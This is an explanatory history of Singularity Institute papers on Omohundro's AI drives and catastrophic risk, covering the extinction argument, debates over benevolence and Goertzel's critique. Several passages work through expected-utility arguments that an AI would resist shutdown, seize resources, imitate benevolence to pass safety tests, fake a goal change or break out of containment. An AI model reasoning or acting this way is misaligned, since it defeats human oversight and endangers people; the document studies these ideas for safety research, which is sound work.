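# Singularity Institute papers on AI drives and catastrophic risk, 2010–2013

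## The AI drives argument before 2010

The AI drives argument holds that a sufficiently capable machine, whatever its goal, will tend to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, because those steps help with nearly any goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set it out in *The basic AI drives* (2008). Between 2010 and 2013 the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation in California, used it to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction even if the machine wasn't hostile and nobody had planned it. Much of that case depends on one inference, that because an AI with an arbitrary goal would acquire resources, people would die as a side effect.

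### Goals, utilities and a chess robot

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. If someone saves money to visit Japan, the trip is more or less a final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. In this literature, wanting doesn't require feelings. A machine wants an outcome if its procedure for choosing actions picks the ones that lead to that outcome.

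Economists describe such a procedure with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Since an agent rarely knows what its action will bring about, it compares actions by their expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ an outcome, $P(o\mid a)$ the probability of that outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ its utility. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins, and its battery is low. If it keeps playing, there is a 50% chance that the battery lasts and it wins four more games, and a 50% chance that the battery dies before it wins any, so the expected utility is 2. If it recharges first, it has less time to play but is certain to win three games, so the expected utility is 3 and the robot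 recharges. The instrumental goal of having a full battery follows from the robot's final goal and some facts about batteries, without anyone having specified it.

Omohundro's own example is also a chess robot, chosen because chess sounds harmless. In March 2008 he had ten minutes to present the argument in Memphis, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI able to work across many domains, as people do). Ron Arkin had just spoken about the ethics of military robots and had joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replied that chess robots could be dangerous too. He said that unless its designers took great care, such a robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting attempts to unplug it, breaking into other computers to copy itself, and stealing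 resources.

Omohundro's argument covers any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He mentions only briefly the important condition that the system must be able, to some degree, to predict the results of its actions and reason from those predictions. An ordinary chess program searches only through board positions, which do not include its power cable. By contrast, the chess robot in Omohundro's argument has a model of the world that includes its cable, its programmers and its own code, and it values wins in that world over a long future.

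### The drives, one by one

The first drive Omohundro lists is *self-improvement*. A capable system can change its own software and hardware, and these changes have unusually large effects because they last. A better chess algorithm, for example, improves every later game. Bad changes also last, and one that subtly altered the system's goal would, judged by the present goal, spoil everything the system did afterwards. Omohundro therefore expects a goal-seeking system to study itself closely before it changes anything, and to work out exactly what its goals are. Programmers may have left those goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. A system that expects its successors to keep modifying themselves has reason to find the goals and write them down clearly.

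Omohundro thought it close to hopeless for designers to forbid self-modification. If a change would serve the system's goal, the system would treat a barrier in the operating system as another obstacle to plan around. He also considered giving the system a sort of revulsion at altering its own code, but answered that it could build another agent to do the modified computation, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and change only that.

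Omohundro bases his account of *rational behaviour*, in the economist's sense, on the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. In his summary, an agent must behave as if it maximised the expected utility of some utility function, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes's rule (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence). Otherwise it is open to exploitation, which means losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Each leg of the trip looks like an improvement, so the traveller keeps going round, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Someone who noticed this could charge the traveller a little for every leg.

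In markets and in nature, such flaws put an agent at a disadvantage only if a competitor already exploits them. A system that examines its own design can look for flaws that nobody has found yet, and Omohundro expects it to remove them where doing so does not take too many resources. The limit of this process is the rational agent of economics. The theorem concerns the consistency of preferences and does not restrict their content, so a perfectly consistent agent might care only about the next five minutes. The argument for the remaining drives also assumes that the agent's goal concerns the state of the world and continues to matter for a long time.

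The drive to *protect the utility function* arises because a system uses its current function to judge every option, including changing that function. A robot that values only chess wins would refuse to adopt a love of checkers because it would foresee winning fewer chess games. The example in the talk is an agent that loves books, to which an arsonist suggests the goal of burning them. Omohundro allows for three unusual cases in which a system would change its utility function. The function may refer to itself, for example by assigning value to the time during which the stored function reads zero. The system may be so short of storage that it gains by deleting the parts of the function it never expects to use. Finally, an agent in a conflict may gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and showing this to its opponent, because the threat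 then becomes credible and deters attack. Omohundro credits this third case to Carl Shulman, who later wrote papers for the Singularity Institute.

The same reasoning applies to whatever the system uses to measure its success. Suppose the chess robot counts its wins in a register. If its designers defined utility as the number in the register, its best plan is to stop playing chess and increase the number directly. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that went without food and sex to keep pressing a lever wired to the pleasure centres of their brains. If the designers defined utility as games actually won, a false count has no value to the robot, so it has a reason to keep the register accurate.

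*Self-protection* needs the least machinery. A robot that someone has switched off wins no games. Suppose that there is a probability $p$ that someone will switch it off, that it would otherwise go on to win $N$ games, and that preventing the shutdown costs it $c$ games. Prevention has the higher expected utility whenever

$$pN>c$$

With 100,000 future wins at stake and a 1% chance of shutdown, the robot would give up anything short of 1,000 wins to avoid being shut down, even if no one had programmed it to fear death. By the same inequality, the robot does better to comply if resistance would probably fail and would provoke people into destroying a robot they might otherwise have left alone, because $c$ is then very large.

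The last drives are *to acquire resources and to use them efficiently*. Omohundro names four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Almost every goal needs some of each, and having more usually allows a better result. A goal about chess does not itself give the robot a reason to avoid taking them from others. Resources are scarce, so the robot also has reason to use them efficiently and save energy for chess. Satiable goals are a possible exception. An agent can almost fully meet such a goal with limited resources, so having more adds little. Winning a single game against a beginner would be an example. How far the argument applies to satiable goals was left to later papers.

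Later writers call these tendencies convergent instrumental goals, meaning instrumental goals that serve almost any final goal. Omohundro later gave the bare logic of the argument in *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016), published on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. Each sentence there is a conditional. For example, if a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. The sentences on copying itself, improving its algorithms and resisting a change of goal have the same form. The logic is hard to reject, but one can dispute the second premise, that the step would help this particular system in its situation enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

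### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

The abstract of "The Basic AI Drives" describes the drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper therefore does not claim that every advanced AI will seize resources, and it ends with a discussion of how to design intelligent technology that leads to a good future for humanity.

Omohundro grants that a safe design exists in which the drives are counteracted, but his account rules out several of the simple ways to counteract them. Barriers around the system would fail because the system has a reason to get past them. Adding a special aversion, such as revulsion at editing its own code, would fail because the rest of the system's goal still rewards finding a way round it. The goal itself would have to change so that the system values the things the drives threaten. The talk ends by calling for designs that include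 human values along with intelligence, but it doesn't show how to build one.

### What Yudkowsky's chapter added

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, took a different approach to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in Oxford University Press's volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006), he remarked that there were no major works on the topic to cite. The chapter mainly criticizes the habit of predicting what an AI will do by imagining oneself in its place.

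That habit works on other people for a biological reason. Suppose a complex organ depends on ten independent genes, each carried by half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 has the whole organ, so natural selection can hardly favour it. Complex machinery can evolve only where its parts are already nearly universal, which is why people everywhere share the same basic emotions. This constraint does not apply to machines. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds, with every human being inside one tiny circle, all biological life inside a slightly larger one, and nothing familiar in the rest. He writes that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

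He also names an error, the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence (a machine far more capable than humans in almost every domain) could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that does not mean the future will be full of them, because nobody has shown that it would want to bake them. One of his examples is the argument that we should not build AI because it could wipe out humanity. As it stands, that argument gives no reason to think the AI would want to.

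Omohundro's resource drive could supply the missing motive, and this is probably the best way to see how the two works fit together. The fit is imperfect because Yudkowsky warns against claims about what all possible minds would do, while Omohundro makes a claim about almost every sufficiently powerful AI. One can hold both views if possible minds differ in their final goals and Omohundro's claim covers only the means to those goals. This still assumes that the minds in question pursue goals by planning and weighing consequences, as the drives require, and the wide variety of possible minds is a reason to wonder how many do.

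The two agree that an AI would try to keep its goals stable. Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want anyone murdered, and he expects an AI able to rewrite its own code to treat its goals the same way. In his view, this stability would lock in a harmful goal, but it also makes it conceivable to build what he calls Friendly AI, an AI with benevolent goals that stay stable as it improves itself. Specifying those goals was a separate difficulty, which the Institute's authors later explained by the complexity of value, the claim that what humans value has no short description.

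In the chapter's best-known sentence, Yudkowsky writes that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, but that their bodies contain atoms it could put to another use. He is describing a scenario, whose details he presents as a guess, in which a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person obtains molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) within about a week. The machine can then rearrange the matter of the solar system. Yudkowsky argues that this would kill everyone unless the machine's choices took account of the effects on living things, so indifference would be enough to cause human extinction. He doesn't explain in that sentence why the machine would have a use for the atoms, but Omohundro's argument provides a reason for goals that more matter would help achieve.

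### What was missing, and the Institute that took it up

By 2008, the pieces of an argument that AI could cause human extinction were in print, but in different places. Omohundro's talk argues that even a chess robot could steal and harm whoever is in its way, but it concludes only that designers must be careful and does not extend the argument to extinction. Yudkowsky's chapter reaches extinction through enormous technical power and a fast intelligence explosion (a process in which AI systems improve AI systems until they far surpass humanity), but it does not derive the machine's use for our atoms from the goals it might have. The argument still needed a premise-by-premise account of how the behavior Omohundro described could lead to extinction.

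Neither work settles what an AI would do if it might lose. Omohundro writes about sufficiently powerful systems. Yudkowsky recommends that designers assume a machine has absolute power, because a design that fails under that assumption is a bad design. This is a sensible enough engineering principle, but it doesn't predict what an AI would do. By the inequality above, a weaker machine with the same drives might bargain or wait.

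"The Basic AI Drives" appeared in the proceedings of a new conference for people who wanted to build general AI. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" was written for a broad audience and spent many pages on common mistakes, using examples such as *The Matrix* and bug-eyed monsters. No version of the argument engaged with the literature of philosophers and mainstream AI researchers and answered the objections they would raise.

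The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence took on this work. Yudkowsky and Shulman wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) with Anna Salamon, Rolf Nelson, Steven Kaas, Steve Rayhawk and Tom McCabe. They describe the Institute's work as research, education and conferences, and concede that it was too small to do all the research it thought necessary. It hosted visiting fellows and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where Omohundro had presented a paper on self-improving AI in 2007. The Institute published many papers itself, including an early technical work, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Others appeared in conference proceedings and, in 2012, in a Springer volume. In 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and published Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*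 (2013) under that name. It also reissued older papers under the new name, so a report from 2010 may now carry the MIRI name.

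## Extinction as a side effect, and why intelligence would not prevent it (2010)

The Singularity Institute made the step from AI drives to human extinction in two paragraphs of "Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence", under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". Yudkowsky and colleagues begin by dismissing the robot rebellion of science fiction, in which machines resent their low status the way a primate might. They think the danger comes from the fact that people need scarce resources to stay alive, and an AI may have another use for them. Put in order, their premises are these:

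1. Human survival requires scarce resources, and AIs may want those resources for something else.
2. Many AIs will come to maximise some goal.
3. A superintelligent AI with access to data networks and autonomous robots could take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.
4. If it found a use for this energy that served its goal better than supporting human life, humans would be unlikely to survive.
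5. An unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because it could not pursue its goal if people destroyed it first.

They conclude that many AI designs could look safe at first and still cause human extinction if people developed them to the point of an intelligence explosion. People would die as a side effect of the machine rearranging the Earth to suit its goal.

The 2010 paper cites Omohundro on the competition over resources and on the tendency to maximise a goal. He had not said what this would mean for people, who need the same energy as the machines. The paper gives no source for its claim about what a superintelligence could physically do. That claim resembles the scenario in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, with robots and data networks in place of nanotechnology.

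The paper's one example of a dangerous goal comes from a 2004 essay on evolution by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. If AIs develop under evolutionary pressure, selection favours the ones that value their own reproduction, and these would rather spend resources on copies of themselves than on people. The example is convenient because an AI that wants copies always has a use for more energy. Nobody would expect the same selection to act on a railway company's train-scheduling system, so for that system the argument must rely on Omohundro's more general claim.

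The premise about imitated benevolence is new, though it follows from the drive to self-protection. It weakens the most obvious safety measure, which is to watch how an AI behaves before trusting it. Suppose an engineer thinks a new AI is equally likely to be benevolent or dangerous, and gives it twenty independent tests that a benevolent AI would always pass. If a dangerous AI would also always pass them, the engineer should still consider the two equally likely. If a dangerous AI would fail each test with a probability of one in ten, it would pass all twenty with a probability of $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$, and passing them all would raise the chance that the AI is benevolent to about 89%. The value of such tests therefore depends heavily on how consistently a dangerous AI could imitate benevolence while people were still able to stop it.

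Yudkowsky and colleagues hedge nearly every step of the argument. "Many" AIs maximise a goal, a superintelligence "could" harvest the energy, an unsafe AI "might" pretend, and the result "could" be extinction. They give no probabilities. The most important hedge is the "if" in the premise about a better use for the energy, because that premise connects a machine's pursuit of resources to a threat to people.

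### When the machine would gain

The condition is easier to examine when written out. Let $h$ be the energy that keeps humanity alive, $E$ the energy the machine already has, and $U$ its utility as a function of the energy it can spend on its goal. Let $B$ be whatever the survival of humanity adds to that utility. Leaving aside the risk of a fight, which matters for weaker machines, the machine does better by taking the energy whenever

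$$U(E+h)-U(E)>B$$

Suppose that $h$ would power another ten million games a year for the chess robot. As long as people repair its hardware, and their repairs are worth fifty million games a year, the robot does better to keep them alive. Once other robots can do the repairs, $B$ falls to almost nothing, and the chess robot, which was indifferent to people all along, does better not to keep them alive.

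The inference can also fail on either side of the inequality. The left side may be close to zero if the machine's goal is satiable. On the right side, $B$ may be large because people are useful to the machine or because its goal includes their welfare. The argument for extinction therefore applies only to a machine that has a use for more energy, no longer depends on people and doesn't care about them.

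Yudkowsky and colleagues can set aside the risk of a fight because they have in mind a machine that is already far more capable than us. They admit that an AI improving itself may run into diminishing returns as the easiest improvements run out, and that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate, but they still expect it to be high. By the time someone writes the software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies at great speed. They also suggest that humans are "the first and possibly dumbest species" able to build a technological civilisation, which would leave a lot of room for smarter minds. On this account, an AI might stop needing people before researchers and governments had safety measures ready.

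### Would a wiser machine be kinder?

Many people who hear this argument reply that anything so intelligent would know better. Experience gives this some support, since people who learn more about others often treat them better. The Institute's critics are not the only ones to have raised the idea. Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that ethics is at least partly a cognitive pursuit, and that a superintelligence should to that extent be better at it than we are. In terms of the inequality, the objection is that intelligence itself would raise $B$.

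Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman presented *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* at a conference on computing and philosophy in October 2010. They consider three ways in which intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. The machine might help people because it gets something in return, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either too weak to protect people or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers arrange for it.

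People often cooperate out of self-interest. *Benevolence*, an entry Fox edited in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, mentions the hope of a favour in return, the value of a good reputation, and society's rewards and punishments. A machine with an arbitrary goal could have the same reasons to cooperate, but they apply only while the two sides have roughly equal power. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon, who criticised a talk Fox gave on the subject, reports in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) that Fox said this kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, and that people may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence.

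Fox's example was the way humans treat animals, particularly horses. It is a good example because people kept many horses for their labour and needed far fewer once engines did the same work more cheaply, even though the horses could pull carts as well as before. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, so people could still earn something by working for the machine. But they might not earn enough to buy the energy they live on, and a machine that can simply take that energy has no need to trade for it.

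Cannon thought the example too narrow and pointed to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. But people who campaign for horses do not expect the horses to repay them, so the movement is evidence that humans can come to value other creatures for their own sake. It does not affect Fox's claim about self-interest.

A machine might do better by becoming benevolent than by deciding case by case whether to behave well. People are more willing to deal with someone whose good motives they can see, so anyone who can show their motives gains by having good ones. If the machine stayed benevolent after it no longer needed people's cooperation, they would still be safe.

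This requires conditions that a superintelligence may not meet. People must be able to tell a real disposition from an imitation, which they couldn't do if an AI imitated benevolence well. The machine must also change its goal while it still needs people's trust. Omohundro's argument about protecting the utility function counts against such a change, since an agent that changes its goal is generally less likely to achieve its original one.

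The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Omohundro had already allowed for an agent that gives itself a real desire for revenge in order to deter attack. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström extended this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They argue that an AI might have an instrumental reason to change its utility function, because doing so could help it cooperate, bargain, make promises and threats, and resist blackmail. This works only if other agents can at least partly observe the function and treat the AI differently because of what they see.

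An example with invented numbers shows how people might benefit. Suppose an AI would achieve 100 units of its goal if its owners released it, but there is only a 10% chance that they will, so it can expect 10 units. It could rewrite its goal, in a way the owners can check, so that it would always leave people the energy they need. By the standard of its present goal, it would then achieve 99 units if released. If the change raised the chance of release to 90%, it could expect $0.9\times 99=89.1$ units, so it should make the change. But if it could fake the change successfully, it would expect $0.9\times 100=90$ units, and if it had a 95% chance of breaking out by itself, it would expect 95. The sincere change is the best option only while people can both check the AI's goal and contain it.

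The case is a good reply to the claim that an intelligent agent never has reason to give up its final goal. It also means that intelligence and goals are not fully independent, because some combinations of the two would not last. It gives much less support to the idea that intelligence brings benevolence, because by the same reasoning an AI could acquire a desire for revenge, and it would bargain with whoever could hurt it, which might be another AI.

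A person who starts out helping others for advantage sometimes comes to value them for their own sake. According to the LessWrong entry, Immanuel Kant described this change, but it is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI because a new goal would interfere with its existing one.

Yudkowsky and colleagues reason in the same way, so they see no hope in a separate conscience module that would restrain the AI against its own preferences. Designers would instead have to choose, from the enormous range of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly from the start.

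In his talk, Fox considered the goals a machine might begin with. Simple goals could lead it to consume the things people value. Complex goals correspond to different ways of arranging the atoms of the universe, and humanity can survive in only a narrow set of those arrangements. Cannon found this the most interesting part of the talk. The argument suggests that a machine would be unlikely to protect people by accident, but it is little help in estimating how often designers who tried to protect them would succeed.

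Cannon also asked whether a machine could succeed at winning chess, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed the context that makes those pursuits possible. He has a point about money, at least if the goal is to be rich in the ordinary sense. But a machine whose goal is a large bank balance doesn't need anywhere to spend the money, and one whose goal is to have no cases of cancer could achieve it by killing everyone.

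Cannon's other objection is harder to answer. Fox had assumed that a superintelligence would not have the competing and contradictory goals that lead many people to change over time. Cannon replied that natural minds, and even existing computer programs, do have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context. If advanced AI is like that, the argument that its goals would be stable fails. There would still be no particular reason to expect its goals to become benevolent, and Cannon agreed with Fox that engineers should build in benevolence deliberately rather than wait for it to emerge.

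### Moral truth and rational machines

Philosophers disagreed about whether wisdom brings kindness long before AI. David Hume held that reason can tell us how to get what we want but cannot by itself tell us what to want. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, so anyone who reasoned perfectly would act morally. In a 2010 journal article, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers applied this dispute to AI. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary on LessWrong, most ideas about giving a machine good values assume that Hume was right and that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right, designers would have less control over what a superintelligence valued, but its values would improve as it became more rational.

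A superintelligence's moral insight would keep people alive only if some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone wants, the superintelligence finds them, and finding them changes what it does. Those truths must also require it to leave people the resources they need. A moral theory that ranks outcomes by total happiness, for example, might not require this.

Most of the argument has been over whether a machine that understands what is right would act on it. Vincent Müller and a co-author argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity should also be able to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. A reader replied under their forum post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, by imagining himself in the machine's place, with the real humanity in a secret prison and everyone he met a simulated character. If told that it is more honourable to win at Go by skill than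 by bribery, he would understand the sentence but care only about what his reputation could do for the prisoners. If told that world domination would make people suffer, he would answer that these people are not conscious. The first answer plausibly shows how someone could understand a moral claim without being moved by it. The second relies on a factual belief that a superintelligence would presumably not share, so it doesn't show what a machine would do if it knew that people suffer.

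In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, defends the Institute's side of this question. He argues that a superintelligence with final goals bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement, because it would usually have no instrumental reason to make them moral. He also rejects the objection from moral realism (there are objective moral facts) and moral internalism (to judge an act wrong is necessarily to have some motive against it). Someone who accepts both views can still ask how strong the motive would be. People who believe that eating meat is wrong sometimes eat it, and a machine with a great deal to gain might treat its moral judgement as one consideration among others.

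The replies by Dung and Fox assume that the machine has a settled goal to protect. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, questions that assumption. If the goals we would want a superintelligence to have are too complex to program, it will have to learn them, which will require reasoning about what its final goals should be. Petersen argues that such reasoning could be ethical by nature, because there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's.

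A commenter under the Chalmers summary, who had spent a year at the Institute, suggested something similar. If an AI's creator told it that paperclips have infinite value, and the AI was somewhat confused about what this meant, it might work out that its creator wanted paperclips to make a profit, and wanted the profit for larger human purposes. It might then end up serving those purposes. Another reader replied that this mistakes the cause of a goal for a reason to hold it. Evolution caused people to value friendship, the reader argued, but nobody concludes from this that they ought to value whatever evolution selected for. The commenter thought the idea improbable, and meant it only for AIs that are good at philosophical reflection. The two were perhaps imagining different machines, since a creator's intentions are useful evidence about a machine's goal only while the machine is unsure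 what that goal is.

Yudkowsky and colleagues do not deny that human morality has improved. They write that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. One of their suggestions is to program an AI to do what we would have told it to do if we knew everything it knows. But they expect most random changes in values to make things worse. One explanation for the moral improvement that fits this view is that people already had some sympathy for one another, and new knowledge widened it. A machine without that sympathy could learn the same facts without gaining any.

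If all of this is right, Fox and Shulman have shown that a superintelligence need not be benevolent, but not that it would be dangerous. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016), called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since people are not automatically nice either. The Institute's researchers could answer that people mostly live among others of about equal strength, whom they need and cannot safely rob. Without that check, the reason to expect harm has to come from the resource argument, which applies only to machines that meet its conditions.

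### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, thought the Institute claimed far more than anyone had shown. The Institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute and was still one of its advisers. He published a reply in October 2010, after readers influenced by the Institute told him they hoped his work would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody.

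In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) disputed the claim that building advanced general AI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, is *highly likely* to bring the human race to an involuntary end. He accepted that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics but had not found a clear logical argument for the stronger claim, so he pieced one together from what he had heard and read.

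Goertzel's reconstruction starts from the space of all possible minds. A mind drawn from it at random would very probably not be friendly to humans, and might be willing to use their molecules for its own ends. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. But he thought broad intelligence may tend to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would discourage a mind from squashing other sentient beings, though he wasn't at all certain of it. Fox and Shulman's arguments apply to that hope. The premise of a random draw also has a simpler problem, since engineers choose designs and reject the ones that behave badly. A defender of the Institute could answer that engineers can select only for the behaviour they see, and that minds with very different goals may behave alike while they are weak.

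The next premise is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift until it had little respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms. This is a reasonable answer to a claim about drift, but the Institute's fragility claim was mainly about how much would be lost if a design left out part of human values, and the history of those values doesn't settle that.

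The next step is the *hard takeoff*, in which an AI that has reached a certain level improves itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel considered this possible but couldn't estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely before some AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human, and he expected AI to approach that level gradually. Yudkowsky and colleagues had given reasons to expect a fast takeoff, mainly the spare hardware and the room for improvement above human intelligence, but these concern what happens after an AI can do research as well as people can. One can accept them and still agree with Goertzel that the years before that point would give some warning. How much warning depends on whether the AIs of those years would behave in ways that showed what they were really like.

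The last premise is that a hard takeoff would very probably produce a machine that did not respect humans' right to exist, unless it began from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel had no strong sense of this probability, and expected it to depend on features of AI systems that researchers would identify by experimenting with early ones. His version mentions a mind's willingness to use our molecules, but omits the Institute's best argument here, Omohundro's resource drive, which would explain why minds with very different goals might all want those molecules.

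Adding the drive strengthens the argument but doesn't justify "highly likely". Suppose someone assigns a 70% probability to each of three steps, assuming the earlier steps happen: a hard takeoff occurs, the resulting machine has a goal that leaves people out, and it has a use for the resources people need and takes them. The chance of all three is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. That would be an appalling risk, and it fits the word "could" used by Yudkowsky and colleagues. To reach 90%, each step would need a probability of about 97%, and nothing the Institute had published by 2010 supports figures that high.

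### Proof first or experiments first

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AI. A proof about a machine in the real world depends on assumptions about physics, and physicists sometimes revise their theories. "Safety" and "friendliness" are too vague to state as a precise mathematical goal. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, which he thought might be a path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

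Yudkowsky and colleagues had asked for a more modest guarantee than the one under criticism. Nobody could prove by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. Similarly, they hoped for strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, but not about the results. They wanted guarantees about self-modification because an AI can recover from a failed tactic by updating its model of the world, but it might make a million successive changes to its own code, and it must not make even one that is catastrophic.

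This answers the worry about unpredictability, because we can know what a chess program is looking for without knowing its next move. It also partly answers the worry about physics, since the guarantee concerns code running on a chip. It does not address the vagueness of "friendliness", but the two sides disagreed less on that point than their tone suggests. Institute researchers also thought human values were too complicated to write down as a fixed list, and suggested that an AI might learn them by observing people and asking questions.

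Goertzel proposed an alternative in the later part of the essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reposted. He would build early general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as going on to superhuman AI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong. He was much more worried about malicious people using early AIs for destruction than about hard takeoffs. He also saw harm in waiting, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure.

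The Institute's authors also expected AI to help eradicate disease, and thought that its benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. But they could not accept relying on the good behaviour of early systems. An artificial toddler that shares its toys may do so because it values sharing, or because it can't yet get the toys any other way, and the difference might not show until it was much stronger. Goertzel could reply that toddlers are bad at lying, and that a theory of machine ethics worked out without machines to test it on is also likely to be wrong. His programme looks safest if AIs can do harm well before they can hide their aims, because researchers would then see the harm coming, but nobody in 2010 had evidence about which ability would come first.

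The two sides resumed the discussion in January 2012, by which time Luke Muehlhauser was the Institute's Executive Director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with what the two agree on, including that humanity is on a risky course in general. Goertzel was willing to call it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, a possibility he had never disputed.

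## When an AI would fight and when it would cooperate (2010)

The argument that an AI's pursuit of resources would lead to human extinction assumed an AI powerful enough to take what people live on without risk. Shulman (2010), who co-authored that argument, dropped the assumption in a separate paper the same year, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He considered AIs that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. He argued that the drives are less threatening in such an AI than the analysis of very powerful machines suggests, because the AI is less likely to win a conflict and so has less motive to start one when it could cooperate instead.

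Lowering an AI's chance of winning a fight can protect people more by discouraging it from attacking than by making an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose its chance of winning drops from 99% to 50%. If it attacks either way, the danger to people falls by about half. If the drop leads it to cooperate, the danger from that AI disappears, at least while its chances stay low.

### The threshold for an attack

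Shulman thought that the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how the AI's expected utility from cooperating compares with what it would get from fighting and winning, or from fighting and losing. The formula here is a reconstruction of that comparison. Let $W$ be the AI's utility if it wins, $F$ its utility if it fights and fails, $C$ its utility if it cooperates, and $p$ its own estimate of its chance of winning. It attacks if

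$$pW+(1-p)F>C$$

which is the same as

$$p>\frac{C-F}{W-F}$$

The AI attacks only if its confidence that it will win exceeds the fraction on the right. With $W=100$ and $F=0$, an AI that loses gets nothing. For an AI that wants ever more resources, anything people let it have is small compared with the whole universe. If cooperation is worth 10 to it, it attacks whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 10%. An AI with a satiable goal might get 95 from cooperating, because a modest share of resources already gives it nearly everything it wants, so it attacks only above 95%. If both AIs think they have an even chance, the first attacks and the second cooperates.

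An AI that is almost certain to win attacks in both cases. Whether a weaker AI attacks depends on how much larger $W$ is than $C$. Omohundro's resource drive implies that $W$ is larger, but not by how much.

Shulman made two proposals for a world in which nobody can build robustly safe AI. Designers could give AIs resource demands that are easy to satiate, so that a small share of resources is worth almost as much to them as victory. People could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gains by cooperating and what it gains by successful aggression, for instance by promising a cooperative AI a larger share. Neither proposal requires the AI to care about anyone, and both raise the chance of success it would need before choosing to fight.

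### Would most AIs prefer the sure thing?

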